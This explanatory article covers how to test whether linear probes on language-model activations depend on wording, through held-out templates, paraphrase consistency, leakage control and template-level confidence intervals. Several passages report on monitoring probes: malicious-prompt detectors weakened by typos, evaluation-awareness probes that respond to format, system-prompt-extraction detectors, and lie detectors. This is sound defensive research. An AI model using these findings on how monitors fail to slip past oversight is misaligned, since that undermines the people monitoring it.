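# Testing whether probes depend on wording: held-out templates and paraphrase consistency

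## What does it mean for a probe not to depend on wording?

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from a language model's internal activity as it processes the text. The property might be whether a statement is true, whether a passage contains the answer to a question, or whether a user's message is an attack. Researchers use probes to learn what information a model carries, and developers use them to monitor live systems. Both uses assume that the probe responds to the text's meaning. A probe that responds to wording instead can score well on data phrased like its training data and fail when the phrasing changes.

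### From a sentence to a score

A language model splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and passes them through a series of processing stages called layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers for every token. This vector is the activation at that layer and token position. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta often used in this research, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 entries.

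To make a probe, a researcher runs labelled sentences through a model while keeping its weights fixed. For each sentence, the researcher keeps one activation, h, from a chosen layer and token position. The position is usually that of the last token, because each token's activation in these models can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last can depend on the whole sentence. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted truth probes at every layer of four models, using the activation at the full stop ending each statement.

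What remains is to fit a weight vector w with as many entries as h. The probe's score is

s = w · h + b

or in words: multiply each entry of h by the matching entry of w, add up the products, and add a constant b, which some researchers leave out. Geometrically, w is a direction among the activations, and the score measures how far along it a sentence lies. A threshold turns the score into a verdict, for instance "true" above it and "false" below.

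There are two common ways to compute w. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1 and adjusts w until those probabilities fit the training labels as closely as possible. Difference-in-means sets w to the average activation of the true sentences minus the average activation of the false ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, favoured difference-in-means because logistic regression can tilt w to avoid interference from other features that vary in the training data, even features unrelated to truth. In the larger models they tested, the two methods classified new datasets about equally well.

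The most common measure of how well a probe separates its classes is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and a value below 0.5 means the signal is reversed, as *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) notes. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding ten to every score leaves it unchanged. This is convenient when no threshold has been chosen, but misleading when one has, because the same shift can change which examples the probe classifies as positive.

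The way w is fitted affects how much a probe depends on wording. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) reports an experiment in which a logistic probe was fitted on prompts that call for a Yes or No, with varying penalties on large weights, then applied unchanged to prompts that call for an A or B. Under a heavy penalty, the logistic direction approaches the difference-in-means direction, and the probe transferred well, scoring 0.84 on Yes/No prompts and 0.82 and 0.81 on the two orderings of A and B. Under a light penalty, the Yes/No score fell only to 0.79, but the other two fell to 0.69 and 0.62. The penalty with the best Yes/No score was already light enough that transfer had begun to fall, so tuning on Yes/No data alone would have picked a worse probe for the A/B prompts.

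### One fact in several wordings

The item is the content that the probe is supposed to judge, here the claim that Paris is in France. A template is a fixed wording with slots for items, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", which Marks and Tegmark used. Format is the layout around the content. The same sentence can stand alone, or it can sit inside a question to the model, as in one of the prompts that Poulis and colleagues tried. Three templates and two formats give six texts for a single item:

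| Template | Plain statement | Question to the model |
|---|---|---|
| The city of [city] is in [country]. | The city of Paris is in France. | Is the following correct? The city of Paris is in France. Answer: |
| [city] lies within [country]. | Paris lies within France. | Is the following correct? Paris lies within France. Answer: |
| [country] is where you will find [city]. | France is where you will find Paris. | Is the following correct? France is where you will find Paris. Answer: |

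A paraphrase rewords an item without changing its meaning or label, so any two entries in one column are paraphrases of each other. A person or a model can also paraphrase a sentence freely, without using a template. Changing the template does not always produce a paraphrase. For example, "The city of [city] is not in [country]" uses almost the same words but reverses the label.

Changing the format can also change the token a probe reads. In the table, the last token is a full stop on the left and a colon on the right, so a last-token probe reads activations at a different symbol in each format. When Poulis and colleagues replaced the colon with a full stop, the fitted direction stayed close to the original, especially in the later layers. They could therefore attribute the differences between formats to something other than the punctuation.

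Which changes in wording a probe should ignore depends on the property it detects. Politeness lies in the phrasing, so a politeness probe has to depend on wording. The definitions here suit properties like truth, which can stay the same when a sentence is reworded.

Write h(i,t) for the activation that item i produces in template t, and s(i,t) for the probe's score on it (t can include the format where that varies too). A probe has surface invariance over a set of meaning-preserving templates if

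s(i,t) = s(i,t′)

for every item i and every pair of templates t and t′ in the set. Put in the formula for the score and the constant cancels, leaving w · (h(i,t) − h(i,t′)) = 0. The condition therefore allows the activations to change with the wording, provided that the change lies at right angles to w. It has to allow this, because activations change a great deal. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, found that a single typing error rotates the activation at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees on average.

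No real probe is completely independent of wording, so the practical question is how much its scores vary between wordings relative to the gap between true and false items. The answer applies only to the templates tested. Scores that vary little across five statement templates may still shift on a sixth, or in a chat transcript.

### Why a random split is no test

The ordinary way to check a classifier is to shuffle the examples, train on most of them and score the rest. Marks and Tegmark did this to score a probe on its own dataset: a random 80 per cent for training, the remaining 20 per cent for testing. Each of their curated datasets follows a fixed pattern of wording, so every test sentence in such a split has the same frame as the sentences the probe learned from. (They also tested on other datasets, for this reason among others.)

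Mixing several templates before shuffling barely helps. Suppose a template contributes a hundred sentences and each has a one-in-five chance of going to the test set. The template is new to the probe only if all hundred go there, which has a probability of 0.2 to the power of 100, or about one in 10^70. *Sanitizing Synthetic Training Data Generation for Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs* (2020) describes the same problem in a dataset outside the probing literature. Random partitioning had put questions from one template on both sides of the split, so a model could do well by memorising templates.

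Shared templates matter because a probe can use any feature that correlates with the label, and some features do so only in certain wordings. Marks and Tegmark offer "close association" as a candidate. Beijing and China are closely associated, so association matches truth in "The city of Beijing is in China" but not in "The city of Beijing is not in China." Similarly, the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to a statement correlated with truth at 0.85 on the plain city statements and at −0.63 on the negated ones. A probe built on such a feature would pass a test on any random split of the plain statements.

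Poulis and colleagues observed this pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their probe for plain city statements was nearly perfect on held-out statements of the same form from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the same probe's AUROC was about 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, meaning it ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. The problem was gone by the middle layers. Negation changes meaning, so this experiment does not test paraphrases, but it does show that a probe's score on plain statements can be a poor guide to its score on negated ones.

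The template alone can also reveal the label if each class has its own format. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, examined probes meant to distinguish prompts that test the model from prompts in ordinary use. The usual training data contrast benchmark questions, which have a rigid layout, with casual chat messages. Devbunova trained a probe on that contrast and then rewrote the casual messages in benchmark layout. The probe labelled 94.5 per cent of the rewritten messages as tests, but none of a set of conversational prompts that stood in for casually formatted tests. When the training data included both formats for both classes, the probe labelled only 7.2 per cent of the rewritten messages as tests, and all of the conversational stand-ins.

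Random splits are known to leak information between related examples. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes several rows coming from one source item, with some ending up in training and others in the test set. The known remedy is to keep all rows from one item on the same side of the split, which can change results a lot. In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), which probes answers to questions about scientists, one method's AUROC on Llama fell from 0.904 under a random split to 0.765 when all questions about the same person stayed together.

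That remedy deals with items but not with wording. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained one copy of each of five models on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones, then fitted probes to tell the two copies' activations apart. Cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set, gave an AUROC above 0.9997 for four of the five models. Grouping the split by question lowered the figures by at most 0.0192. The AUROC dropped to near chance on paraphrases of the same questions.

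*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) compares probe directions computed from different prompt framings. Noël placed identical task texts inside 36 combinations of framings, some announcing an evaluation and some suggesting everyday use, and computed a difference-in-means direction from each combination. Two directions from the same framings but separate halves of the items had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Across different framings, the similarity was 0.375, an angle of about 68 degrees. Some of the agreement between item halves comes from the uniform construction of Noël's prompts, since another group's more varied prompts made the direction far more sensitive to the choice of items. Even so, comparing halves of Noël's items would not have revealed how much the direction changes with the framing.

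### Two tests that measure different things

In the first test, held-out templates, the researcher trains the probe on some templates and scores it on others, usually with new items as well. The second test, paraphrase consistency, measures how far the probe's score or verdict moves across several wordings of the same item. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) includes a simple version that puts each answer in five wordings, such as "Simply put, [answer]". Variance between correct and incorrect answers was about 17 times the variance across wordings of the same answer. This is a mild test because the new wordings only add a short opening to an unchanged answer.

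The scores s(i,t) form a grid with a row for each item and a column for each template. AUROC on an unseen template compares different items' scores within one column, while consistency compares a single item's scores across its row. A probe can do well on either measure and poorly on the other.

Consistency across paraphrases is useful only if the probe also separates the classes. A probe that gives every input the score 3 is perfectly consistent, but its AUROC is 0.5. A less artificial example is a probe that has learned which continent a city is in. Its score varies from item to item and stays steady under every paraphrase, but it carries no information about whether the statement is true.

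The opposite case is easier to see if one splits the score into parts:

s(i,t) = u(i) + v(t) + r(i,t)

Here u(i) depends only on the item, v(t) is a shift that the template adds to every item's score, and r(i,t) is the wording's effect on that particular item. Surface invariance requires v to be the same for every template and r to be zero. AUROC within a single template cannot detect v. For example, two true items might score 3 and 2 in one template and two false items 1 and 0, while a second template adds 5 to every score. AUROC is 1 within each template, but a threshold of 1.5, which separates true from false perfectly in the first, labels all four items true in the second and gets half of them wrong. AUROC over all eight scores together is 0.75.

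*Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result, though between short scenarios rather than between templates. The probes judged whether a text supplied the answer to a question. Within each new scenario, their ranking was essentially perfect, with an AUROC of 1.000 for both models. With the threshold from training, however, balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on the two classes, where 0.5 is guessing) was only 0.638 for one model and 0.589 for the other. Resetting the threshold on other scenarios raised these to 0.898 and 0.920. We would expect the remaining shortfall if scores still sat at different levels in different scenarios.

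Typing errors have a similar but smaller effect. David and colleagues added about three ordinary typos per message and tested a probe for malicious prompts. Its AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.9980 to 0.9925, but its detection rate at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate fell from 97.4 to 85.4 per cent. Moving the threshold could not restore the original performance, because the scores of malicious messages had shifted more than those of harmless ones. A shift common to all scores does no harm when the goal is only to rank statements within one template. But a monitor applies one threshold to whatever people type, so it needs the rows of the grid to be stable as well as the columns.

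## How is a held-out-template split built, and what has to be held out?

To build a held-out-template split, a researcher writes every item in every template, then sets aside some items and some templates before training the probe. The test texts fall into four groups, depending on whether the item, the template, both or neither appeared in the training data. Only the texts where both are new test whether the probe can classify a new fact in a new wording.

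### The four cells of the grid

Take 100 cities and write one true and one false claim about each, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Italy". That makes 200 items, and 8 templates turn them into 1,600 texts. Suppose the templates form four pairs, with the two templates in a pair built alike, and the researcher holds out one pair and 20 of the cities. This leaves 160 items in 6 templates, or 960 texts. If the researcher trains on 80 per cent of those and keeps the rest for testing, the counts are:

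| Cell | Items × templates | Texts | What a high score could come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Training) | 160 × 6, four-fifths of them | 768 | |
| Both seen | 160 × 6, the other fifth | 192 | Memory of the items, cues tied to the templates, or the property |
| New item, seen template | 40 × 6 | 240 | Cues tied to the templates, or the property |
| Seen item, new template | 160 × 2 | 320 | Memory of the items, or the property |
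| Both new | 40 × 2 | 80 | The property, or a cue that survives both changes |

The linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could plausibly have memorized the items. It has 4,096 weights and only 768 training texts, so it can fit almost any assignment of labels to those texts. Each text in the "both seen" cell shares its item with about four training texts, all with the same label.

The headline figure should come from the "both new" cell, because in every other cell the probe can rely on items or templates it saw in training, and it won't have that shortcut in use. The other cells help explain the headline figure. If the score drops from "new item, seen template" to "both new", the wording is probably responsible, since both cells contain the same 40 items. A drop from "seen item, new template" to "both new" suggests that the items are responsible, because the two templates are the same in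 both cells.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Model's Tell*, used this grid to evaluate detectors of attacks that try to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. Their items were 212 hidden prompts, their templates were 83 attack wordings, and they held out 30 per cent of each. The detectors use a model's token probabilities rather than its activations, but the same test applies to probes. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a detector that used the last 20 tokens of the input had an AUROC of 0.954 when the hidden prompts and attack wordings were both familiar, 0.961 when only the hidden prompts were new, 0.611 when only the attack wordings were new, and 0.624 when both were new. Holding out only hidden prompts would have missed this drop. The drop may be steeper than usual because every attack wording carried the label "attack", so a detector could do well on familiar wordings by recognising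 them.

How much item leakage matters is hard to predict. The previous section mentioned a method in *When the Wrong Key Wins* whose AUROC depended heavily on keeping questions about one person together. On another model, Mistral, the same method scored 0.681 with people kept together and 0.867 with a random split, while another method rose only from 0.824 to 0.846. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, keeping all variants of a problem in one fold (one part of the data in cross-validation) changed the AUROC by at most 0.003 in any of five models. Grouping takes almost no extra work, so there is little reason to skip it in the hope that the leak is small.

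### How much shared templates have inflated scores

Two studies measured the effect of holding out whole templates, though they tested trained models rather than probes. In *Sanitizing Synthetic Training Data Generation for Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs*, Linjordet and Balog used 894,499 pairs of an English question and a matching database query. The dataset did not record which template had produced each pair, so they recovered the templates by matching wording and query structure. They reserved some templates for the test set and drew a validation set from the training templates, so they could score the same trained model on seen and unseen templates. One model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with the correct query on a scale up to 100, was 85.08 on seen templates and 54.39 on unseen ones. All three models scored between 24 and 31 points lower on unseen templates.

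Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, fine-tuned small GPT-3 models on step-by-step solutions written by a larger model. They noticed that many of their datasets reused templates, so they manually grouped the questions in two of them by template and split them again in the same 70:30 ratio. The accuracy of the largest student, with 6.7 billion parameters, fell from 34.44 to 21.39 per cent on arithmetic problems and from 60.36 to 49.07 per cent on questions about dates. The smallest student's accuracy on dates rose from 17.12 per cent, the rate for random guessing, to 22.22 per cent, a difference of about six questions on a test of roughly 110. The two splits also tested different questions, so part of any difference could come from one set being harder.

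Probes for properties of single words have a similar comparability problem. Words that never occur in the training data are mostly rare, so comparing them with familiar words mixes up the effects of novelty and rarity. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) avoids this by splitting the training sentences at random into two halves and training the probe on one. The "seen" words are those found only in that half, and the "unseen" words are those found only in the other, so which words are familiar is random.

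The test case was a probe for parts of speech in a Czech-to-English translation model. With fixed word vectors and 50 training sentences, a linear probe scored 98.5 per cent on seen words and 74.3 per cent on unseen ones. With 30,000 sentences, the gap was still 5.4 points. When the probe used the model's context-dependent states instead, the gap was 3.3 points with 50 sentences and zero with 30,000. These results are for words, not templates, but they show that a probe can memorise its inputs, and that how much it memorises depends on the representation and the amount of training data.

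### Grouping templates into families

Holding out "[city] lies inside [country]" does little to test a probe on new wording if "[city] lies within [country]" stays in the training set. The researcher therefore groups templates into families before splitting and holds out a whole family at a time. Templates belong to the same family if they share a sentence structure or distinctive words, or if they came from the same source, such as one batch of rewrites by one language model.

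Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, applied this rule to probes for harmful requests. The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts in 18 types. Many of the types are designed as safe and unsafe counterparts, with prompts such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos merged the 18 types into 8 groups, each combining safe prompts with the unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words. If matching types had been split between training and test, a probe could have learned to associate "kill" with one label and then been tested on prompts where it had the other. These types differ in content as well as wording, so this was not a pure template test, but the same grouping rule applies to templates.

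Separating matched items can also distort a probe's measured accuracy, and not always upward. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained probes to tell whether a passage contradicts what a model remembers. The data came in pairs, one version of each example with a contradiction and one without. When a random split separated the pairs, accuracy at one layer was 0.244, far worse than guessing, because each separated test text had a near-copy in the training set with the opposite label. Keeping pairs together raised it to 0.56. In the city example, both claims about Paris therefore have to stay on the same side of the split.

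Activations can also be near-duplicates when the texts look different. Zolfaghari expected a probe to find little in two control models fine-tuned on random data unrelated to honesty, but its AUROC was close to 1. Averaging activations over short or templated responses had produced almost identical vectors, and some had ended up on both sides of the split. Zolfaghari removed the leak by assigning each cluster of near-duplicates to a single fold.

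Test items can also leak into training when a dataset grows. Researchers often shuffle with a fixed random seed so that they can reproduce the split, but adding examples changes the result of the shuffle and can move an item from the test set to training. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) recommends assigning each group to training or test by a hash, a number computed from the group's name, which stays the same when the rest of the dataset changes.

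### Balancing labels within each template

Every template should have the same share of positive examples. A full grid guarantees this because each item appears in every template, but using texts collected from elsewhere or filtering out bad paraphrases often makes the shares unequal. Suppose three-quarters of the texts are true in four templates and one-quarter are true in the other four. A probe that detects only the template would reach an AUROC of 0.75 over all the texts, but only 0.5 within any single template.

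The extreme case is a dataset in which each label has its own source. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes a check for this in probes meant to tell apart three kinds of reasoning. An identical probe predicts which of three datasets a question came from, and another classifier uses only the number of answer options. If the source is as easy to predict as the kind of reasoning, the original probe's accuracy is not evidence that it detects reasoning.

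Balancing labels and preventing leaks require separate steps. In one dataset used in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, balancing topics removed the link between topic and label but left related examples on both sides of the split.

AUROC also can't be computed for a template whose examples all have the same label, because it needs both positives and negatives. David and colleagues held out whole datasets instead of templates, and could compute AUROC separately for only 7 of their 29 datasets.

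### Rotating the held-out family

One held-out family gives one result, which may reflect an unusually easy or hard set of templates. The usual remedy is to let every family take a turn. With four families and five groups of 20 cities, the researcher trains 20 probes, each missing one family and one group of cities. Each probe scores the 80 texts that are new to it in both respects, so across the 20 probes every one of the 1,600 texts receives exactly one such score. (That does not make them 1,600 independent tests, since they share templates, items and training data.)

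Rotation also makes the comparison between seen and unseen templates fairer, much as random halving does for words. Each template is used to train some probes and held out from others. The researcher can compare the two groups' AUROC on new items in that template, which controls for the template's difficulty.

Researchers who report only one held-out family may, consciously or not, pick the one that worked best. That choice can change the measured accuracy a lot. When David and colleagues held out each of their datasets in turn, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30 across held-out datasets, compared with about 0.01 across the folds of an ordinary random split.

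### Choosing the settings without looking ahead

Ordinary training does not set a probe's layer, regularisation (the penalty on large weights) or threshold. If the researcher tries several settings and keeps whichever do best on the held-out templates, those templates have influenced the probe and no longer provide a fair test.

Choosing the best layer by its test score inflates the reported AUROC. If none of a model's 32 layers carried information about the label, each layer's AUROC on 40 true and 40 false test texts would still vary around 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.065. If the layers varied independently, the highest of the 32 scores would average about 0.63. Similarity between neighbouring layers reduces this inflation, while having only 40 distinct items behind the 80 texts increases it.

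Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) faced this choice in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. They trained probes on medical statements in textbook style and tested them on unseen facts in that style and three others. Their main results use the best layer for each style, chosen on that style's own test set. They also tried two other rules for selecting a layer. Average AUROC was lower outside textbook style under all three rules, but the size of the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.160 depending on the rule.

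A safer procedure repeats the rotation inside the training data. In the city example, each probe has three training families. For every combination of layer and penalty, the researcher trains on two families and scores the probe on the third, also using new cities, repeating until each family has been scored once. The researcher then picks the combination with the best average score and refits the probe on all three families before using the fourth. Tsatsos chose layers this way, fitting on six groups and scoring on a seventh. For Llama-3.1-8B, the selected layer varied from 12 to 23 depending on which group was held out. Tsatsos kept the penalty at a standard value throughout, which avoids the problem for that setting.

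Choosing the penalty or layer on familiar templates keeps the test fair but may produce a worse probe. The experiment with Yes/No and A/B prompts in the previous section showed this for the penalty, and Yen found something similar for layers. On new examples of the training task, accuracy was higher at layer 20 (0.88) than at layer 28 (0.82), but on a different task, AUROC was only 0.63 at layer 20 and 0.98 at layer 28. The second comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because random directions at layer 28 could score as high as about 0.91 on that task.

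The threshold should come from the inner rotation too. Scores tend to be more extreme on the training texts than on new ones, so a threshold chosen from training scores may be wrong for new texts. The means and standard deviations used to rescale the activations have to be computed from the training texts alone.

### Which scores to report

Adding the same amount to every score in one template leaves the AUROC within that template unchanged, but it can change both the accuracy of a fixed threshold and the pooled AUROC, which ranks the texts from all templates together. With 100 true and 100 false items, each written in 8 templates, there are 800 × 800 = 640,000 ways to pair a true text with a false one. Only 80,000 of those pairs, one in eight, come from the same template. The rest compare texts from different templates, so a shift in one template's scores can change which text ranks higher.

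For probes tested on held-out datasets, David and colleagues report in one case an average within-dataset AUROC of 0.814 and a pooled AUROC of 0.775. Shifts between datasets could explain the gap, but so could rotating the held-out dataset, because a separately trained probe scored each dataset and different probes may not score on the same scale. To measure the effect of templates, a researcher should pool only scores from the same fitted probe.

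Thresholds can fail much more badly than rankings. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90 per cent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. On toxic prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, the same threshold caught between 19 and 34 per cent, depending on the model. For one model that Mishra and colleagues tested, the best threshold on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.04 for one writing style and 1.00 for another.

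Resetting a threshold may take very few labels. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tests probes that predict whether a video has shown enough so far to answer a question. Seven of the test sets had a different share of positive examples from the training data, and on these the old threshold's accuracy averaged 0.2327 below the best achievable. Resetting it on eight labelled videos closed 92.7 per cent of the gap. However, even the best threshold beat a constant answer of "not ready" by at most 0.0281, because most examples were negative. Balanced accuracy would have made this obvious, since a constant answer always scores 0.5.

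No single score covers all of this, so it makes sense to report four together:

| Score | Effect of an equal shift in one template | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC within each unseen template, with the average and the lowest | None | Whether the ranking carries over |
| Balanced accuracy at the threshold from training | Can fall to 0.5 | Whether the probe works unchanged |
| Balanced accuracy after resetting the threshold on a few labelled texts in the new template | Little, if the reset is accurate | Whether a cheap correction is enough |
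| Pooled AUROC from one fitted probe | Usually falls | Whether scores mean the same in different templates |

The texts for resetting the threshold should use items from outside both the training and the test sets.

### Two controls

An AUROC of 0.75 on an unseen template has two possible explanations. The probe's direction may not suit the new wording, or the model may not represent the property clearly there, in which case no linear probe could do much better. To help tell these apart, the researcher can train a new probe on the 160 training items written in the test template, then score the same 40 new items. If this refitted probe gets 0.77, the original does almost as well as a probe trained on that template. If it gets 0.98, the information is available and the original probe fails to use it. The refitted probe learns from fewer texts than the original did, so a fair comparison also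 includes a probe trained on only 160 texts from the original templates.

Near the top of the scale, differences in AUROC look smaller than they are. Tsatsos converts AUROC into the distance between the two classes' average scores, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and the formula assumes that both classes' scores are normally distributed with equal spread. AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.85 correspond to distances of 2.33 and 1.47, so a probe that scores 0.85 where a refitted one scores 0.95 has kept 63 per cent of the available separation. Tsatsos used the measure for a change of model rather than template, and found that a probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B kept 88 per cent of the separation when applied to a model distilled from it.

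A refitted probe can exploit any difference between the classes, including accidental ones, so a high score does not prove that the property itself is readable. Yen fitted probes directly on the test material and got AUROCs of 0.96 or more on the main comparisons at every layer, but also got 1.00 on a control comparison that involved only which version of a source text the model had been given.

The other control is a classifier that uses only the text. The simplest is a bag of words, which counts words and ignores their order. It should be trained and tested on the same split as the probe, with its score reported beside the probe's in every cell. In the city grid it should score about 0.5 on texts that are new in both respects, because each new city appears in one true and one false claim. If it scores 0.7, some of the words predict the label, perhaps because "France" appears more often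 in the true claims than in the false ones.

Tsatsos tried several text-only classifiers, and the best, which counted sequences of three to five characters, had an AUROC of 0.728 on held-out groups of XSTest prompts. The probes scored 0.878 to 0.931. On the OR-Bench prompts, the text-only classifier scored 0.640 and the probes 0.669 to 0.840, so one model's probe beat the classifier by only 0.03. Without the baseline, a reader could take 0.669 as a modest success at detecting harm, when counting character sequences does nearly as well.

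Even simpler baselines are worth trying. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) includes classifiers that use only prompt length or special tokens. Listing the words and phrases that differ most between the classes also helps. One creative-writing dataset in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* still contained a moderator bot's stock message after its compilers had balanced text lengths and removed duplicates. A table of the three-word sequences most typical of each class would have revealed the message.

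## How certain is a result from a handful of templates?

The precision of a held-out-template test depends mainly on how many templates it has, and much less on how many sentences. All sentences in a template share its effect on the probe's scores. If a template lowers every score by 2, true statements that would have scored just above the threshold fall below it, and adding a thousand more sentences in the same template doesn't average out the error.

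### Wordings as a sample

Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone trained probes. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* compares two titles for an imaginary brain-imaging paper. In one, a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the other, it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. The same data could appear under either title, but only the second covers words outside the experiment. To support it, the analysis has to allow for the possibility that other nouns and verbs would have produced a different result.

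In his 1973 paper *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*, the psycholinguist Herbert Clark named the mistake of generalising from a sample of words without accounting for variation among words. Suppose a researcher tests 20 nouns and 20 verbs on many people, finds a difference that holds up across people, and draws a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general. Testing more people gives a more exact average for those 40 words, but doesn't show whether other words would give the same result. Yarkoni points out in *The generalizability crisis* that some random sets of 20 nouns and 20 verbs will favour the nouns and others the verbs. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976), Forster and Dickinson used simulations to show that tests allowing for variation only among people, or only among words, could produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate in extreme cases.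 Tests that allowed for both were too cautious when words varied little, and so more likely to miss real effects.

Yarkoni treats a factor as fixed if changing it would change the research question, and as random if a repeat of the study could use a different sample of examples and still address the same question. Participants are nearly always random. Templates are too, if the claim is that a probe detects false statements however people phrase them. But if a monitor will only ever be used with one prompt, that prompt is part of the research question, and the sentences are the right sampling unit.

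Yarkoni's main example is an experiment that 31 laboratories repeated with more than 2,000 participants. Participants watched a video of a criminal, and those who then described the criminal's face in words were worse at recognising the face later. Every laboratory used the same video, so the data could not show how much the effect varies between videos. Yarkoni assumed that this variance was smaller than the variance between laboratories, and when it was included in the analysis, the 95 per cent interval for the effect included zero. A probe test with 2,000 items in one template likewise cannot show how much the result varies between templates.

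The analogy is imperfect because nobody draws templates at random from all possible wordings. A researcher writes them or asks a language model to. The resulting interval applies to other templates that the same method might have produced, and it can greatly understate the uncertainty for any others. For example, a probe may perform similarly across ten encyclopedia-style templates and still perform very differently on chat messages.

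### Ten templates and 2,000 sentences

Suppose a probe is tested on ten held-out templates, each with its own 200 items. Its accuracy averages 0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.08 across templates. With templates as the unit, the 95 per cent interval for average accuracy on templates of this kind is

mean ± t × s / √T

where s is the standard deviation across templates, T is the number of templates, and t is a multiplier that grows when T is small, because a few templates give only a rough estimate of s. For ten templates t is 2.262, so the interval is 0.85 ± 0.057, or about 0.79 to 0.91.

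Treating the 2,000 sentences as independent gives a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 2,000), or 0.008. Multiplying by 1.96 gives an interval of ±0.016, less than a third as wide as the template interval. A researcher using the narrower interval would conclude that the probe beats a rival method known to score 0.82, but the template interval includes 0.82 and so doesn't support that conclusion.

It takes surprisingly little similarity within templates to cause this. Even if every template were equally hard, the choice of 200 items would make measured accuracy vary with a standard deviation of about 0.025. Removing that from the observed 0.08 leaves √(0.08² − 0.025²), or 0.076, for the templates themselves. This corresponds to a correlation, ρ, of only about 0.045 between two sentences in one template in whether the probe gets them right. But with m sentences per template, the variance of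 the average grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

which is about 10 when m is 200. For estimating accuracy on new wordings, the 2,000 sentences are therefore worth about 200 sentences that each have a template of their own.

The same 2,000 sentences would be more informative if they were spread over more templates. These are the intervals to expect if the templates vary as much as in the example:

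| Templates × items in each | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 2 × 1,000 | ±0.69 |
| 5 × 400 | ±0.097 |
| 10 × 200 | ±0.057 |
| 20 × 100 | ±0.039 |
| 40 × 50 | ±0.029 |

With two templates, the interval is wider than the range from chance to a perfect score. Adding items hardly narrows the interval, which would still be ±0.054 with ten templates and unlimited items. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, instead used many prompts to build a test set for lie detectors. Its roughly 5,000 samples use 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying, and the researchers tuned their detectors on 20 other prompts.

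If several templates belong to one family, it is safer to treat the family as the unit of analysis. Ten templates from three families may hold little more information than three templates, and with three units the critical t value for a 95% confidence interval rises to 4.303.

All these intervals are for the average accuracy over many new templates. A developer who plans to use a single new template needs a wider interval, because accuracy on that template can differ from the average. The formula becomes mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/T), which here gives ±0.19, so accuracy on the next template could plausibly be anywhere from 0.66 to 1.

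### Resampling templates and items

The formula suits an average of accuracies. For other scores, such as the pooled AUROC, bootstrapping is often an easier way to estimate the uncertainty. The researcher draws ten templates at random from the ten tested, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each draw adds all of that template's sentences to a new collection. The researcher computes the score on this collection, repeats the process several thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

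Drawing individual sentences instead would repeat the original mistake, since nearly every collection would then contain all ten templates in about equal proportions.

Resampling by template still gives a somewhat too narrow interval when there are few templates. In the example it would give about ±0.047 instead of ±0.057, because it treats the spread of the ten templates as the true spread and makes no adjustment like the larger multiplier t. With two templates it fails, because the only possible draws are the first template twice, the second twice, or one of each.

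In a full grid, where the same items appear in every template, the choice of items is a second source of error. If the 200 items happen to be easy, they are easy in all ten templates, so comparing templates cannot reveal the problem. Suppose the share of templates in which the probe gets an item right has a standard deviation of 0.25 across items. Including the error from the choice of items then raises the standard error from 0.025 to about 0.030.

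To account for variation in both templates and items, the researcher samples each separately, with replacement, and scores every cell where a sampled template meets a sampled item. An item drawn twice counts twice in every template. In the city grid, the researcher should sample whole cities rather than single claims. This two-way method tends to give slightly wide intervals because it counts the random variation of individual cells more than once.

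A linear mixed-effects model can do the same job. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, a tutorial for psychologists, recommends treating both participants and stimuli as random variables whenever the conclusions should extend to other stimuli of the same kind. For probes, the two random variables would be templates and items. The model handles incomplete grids better than resampling does, but it too has only ten templates from which to estimate how much templates vary.

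### How much the choice of wording matters

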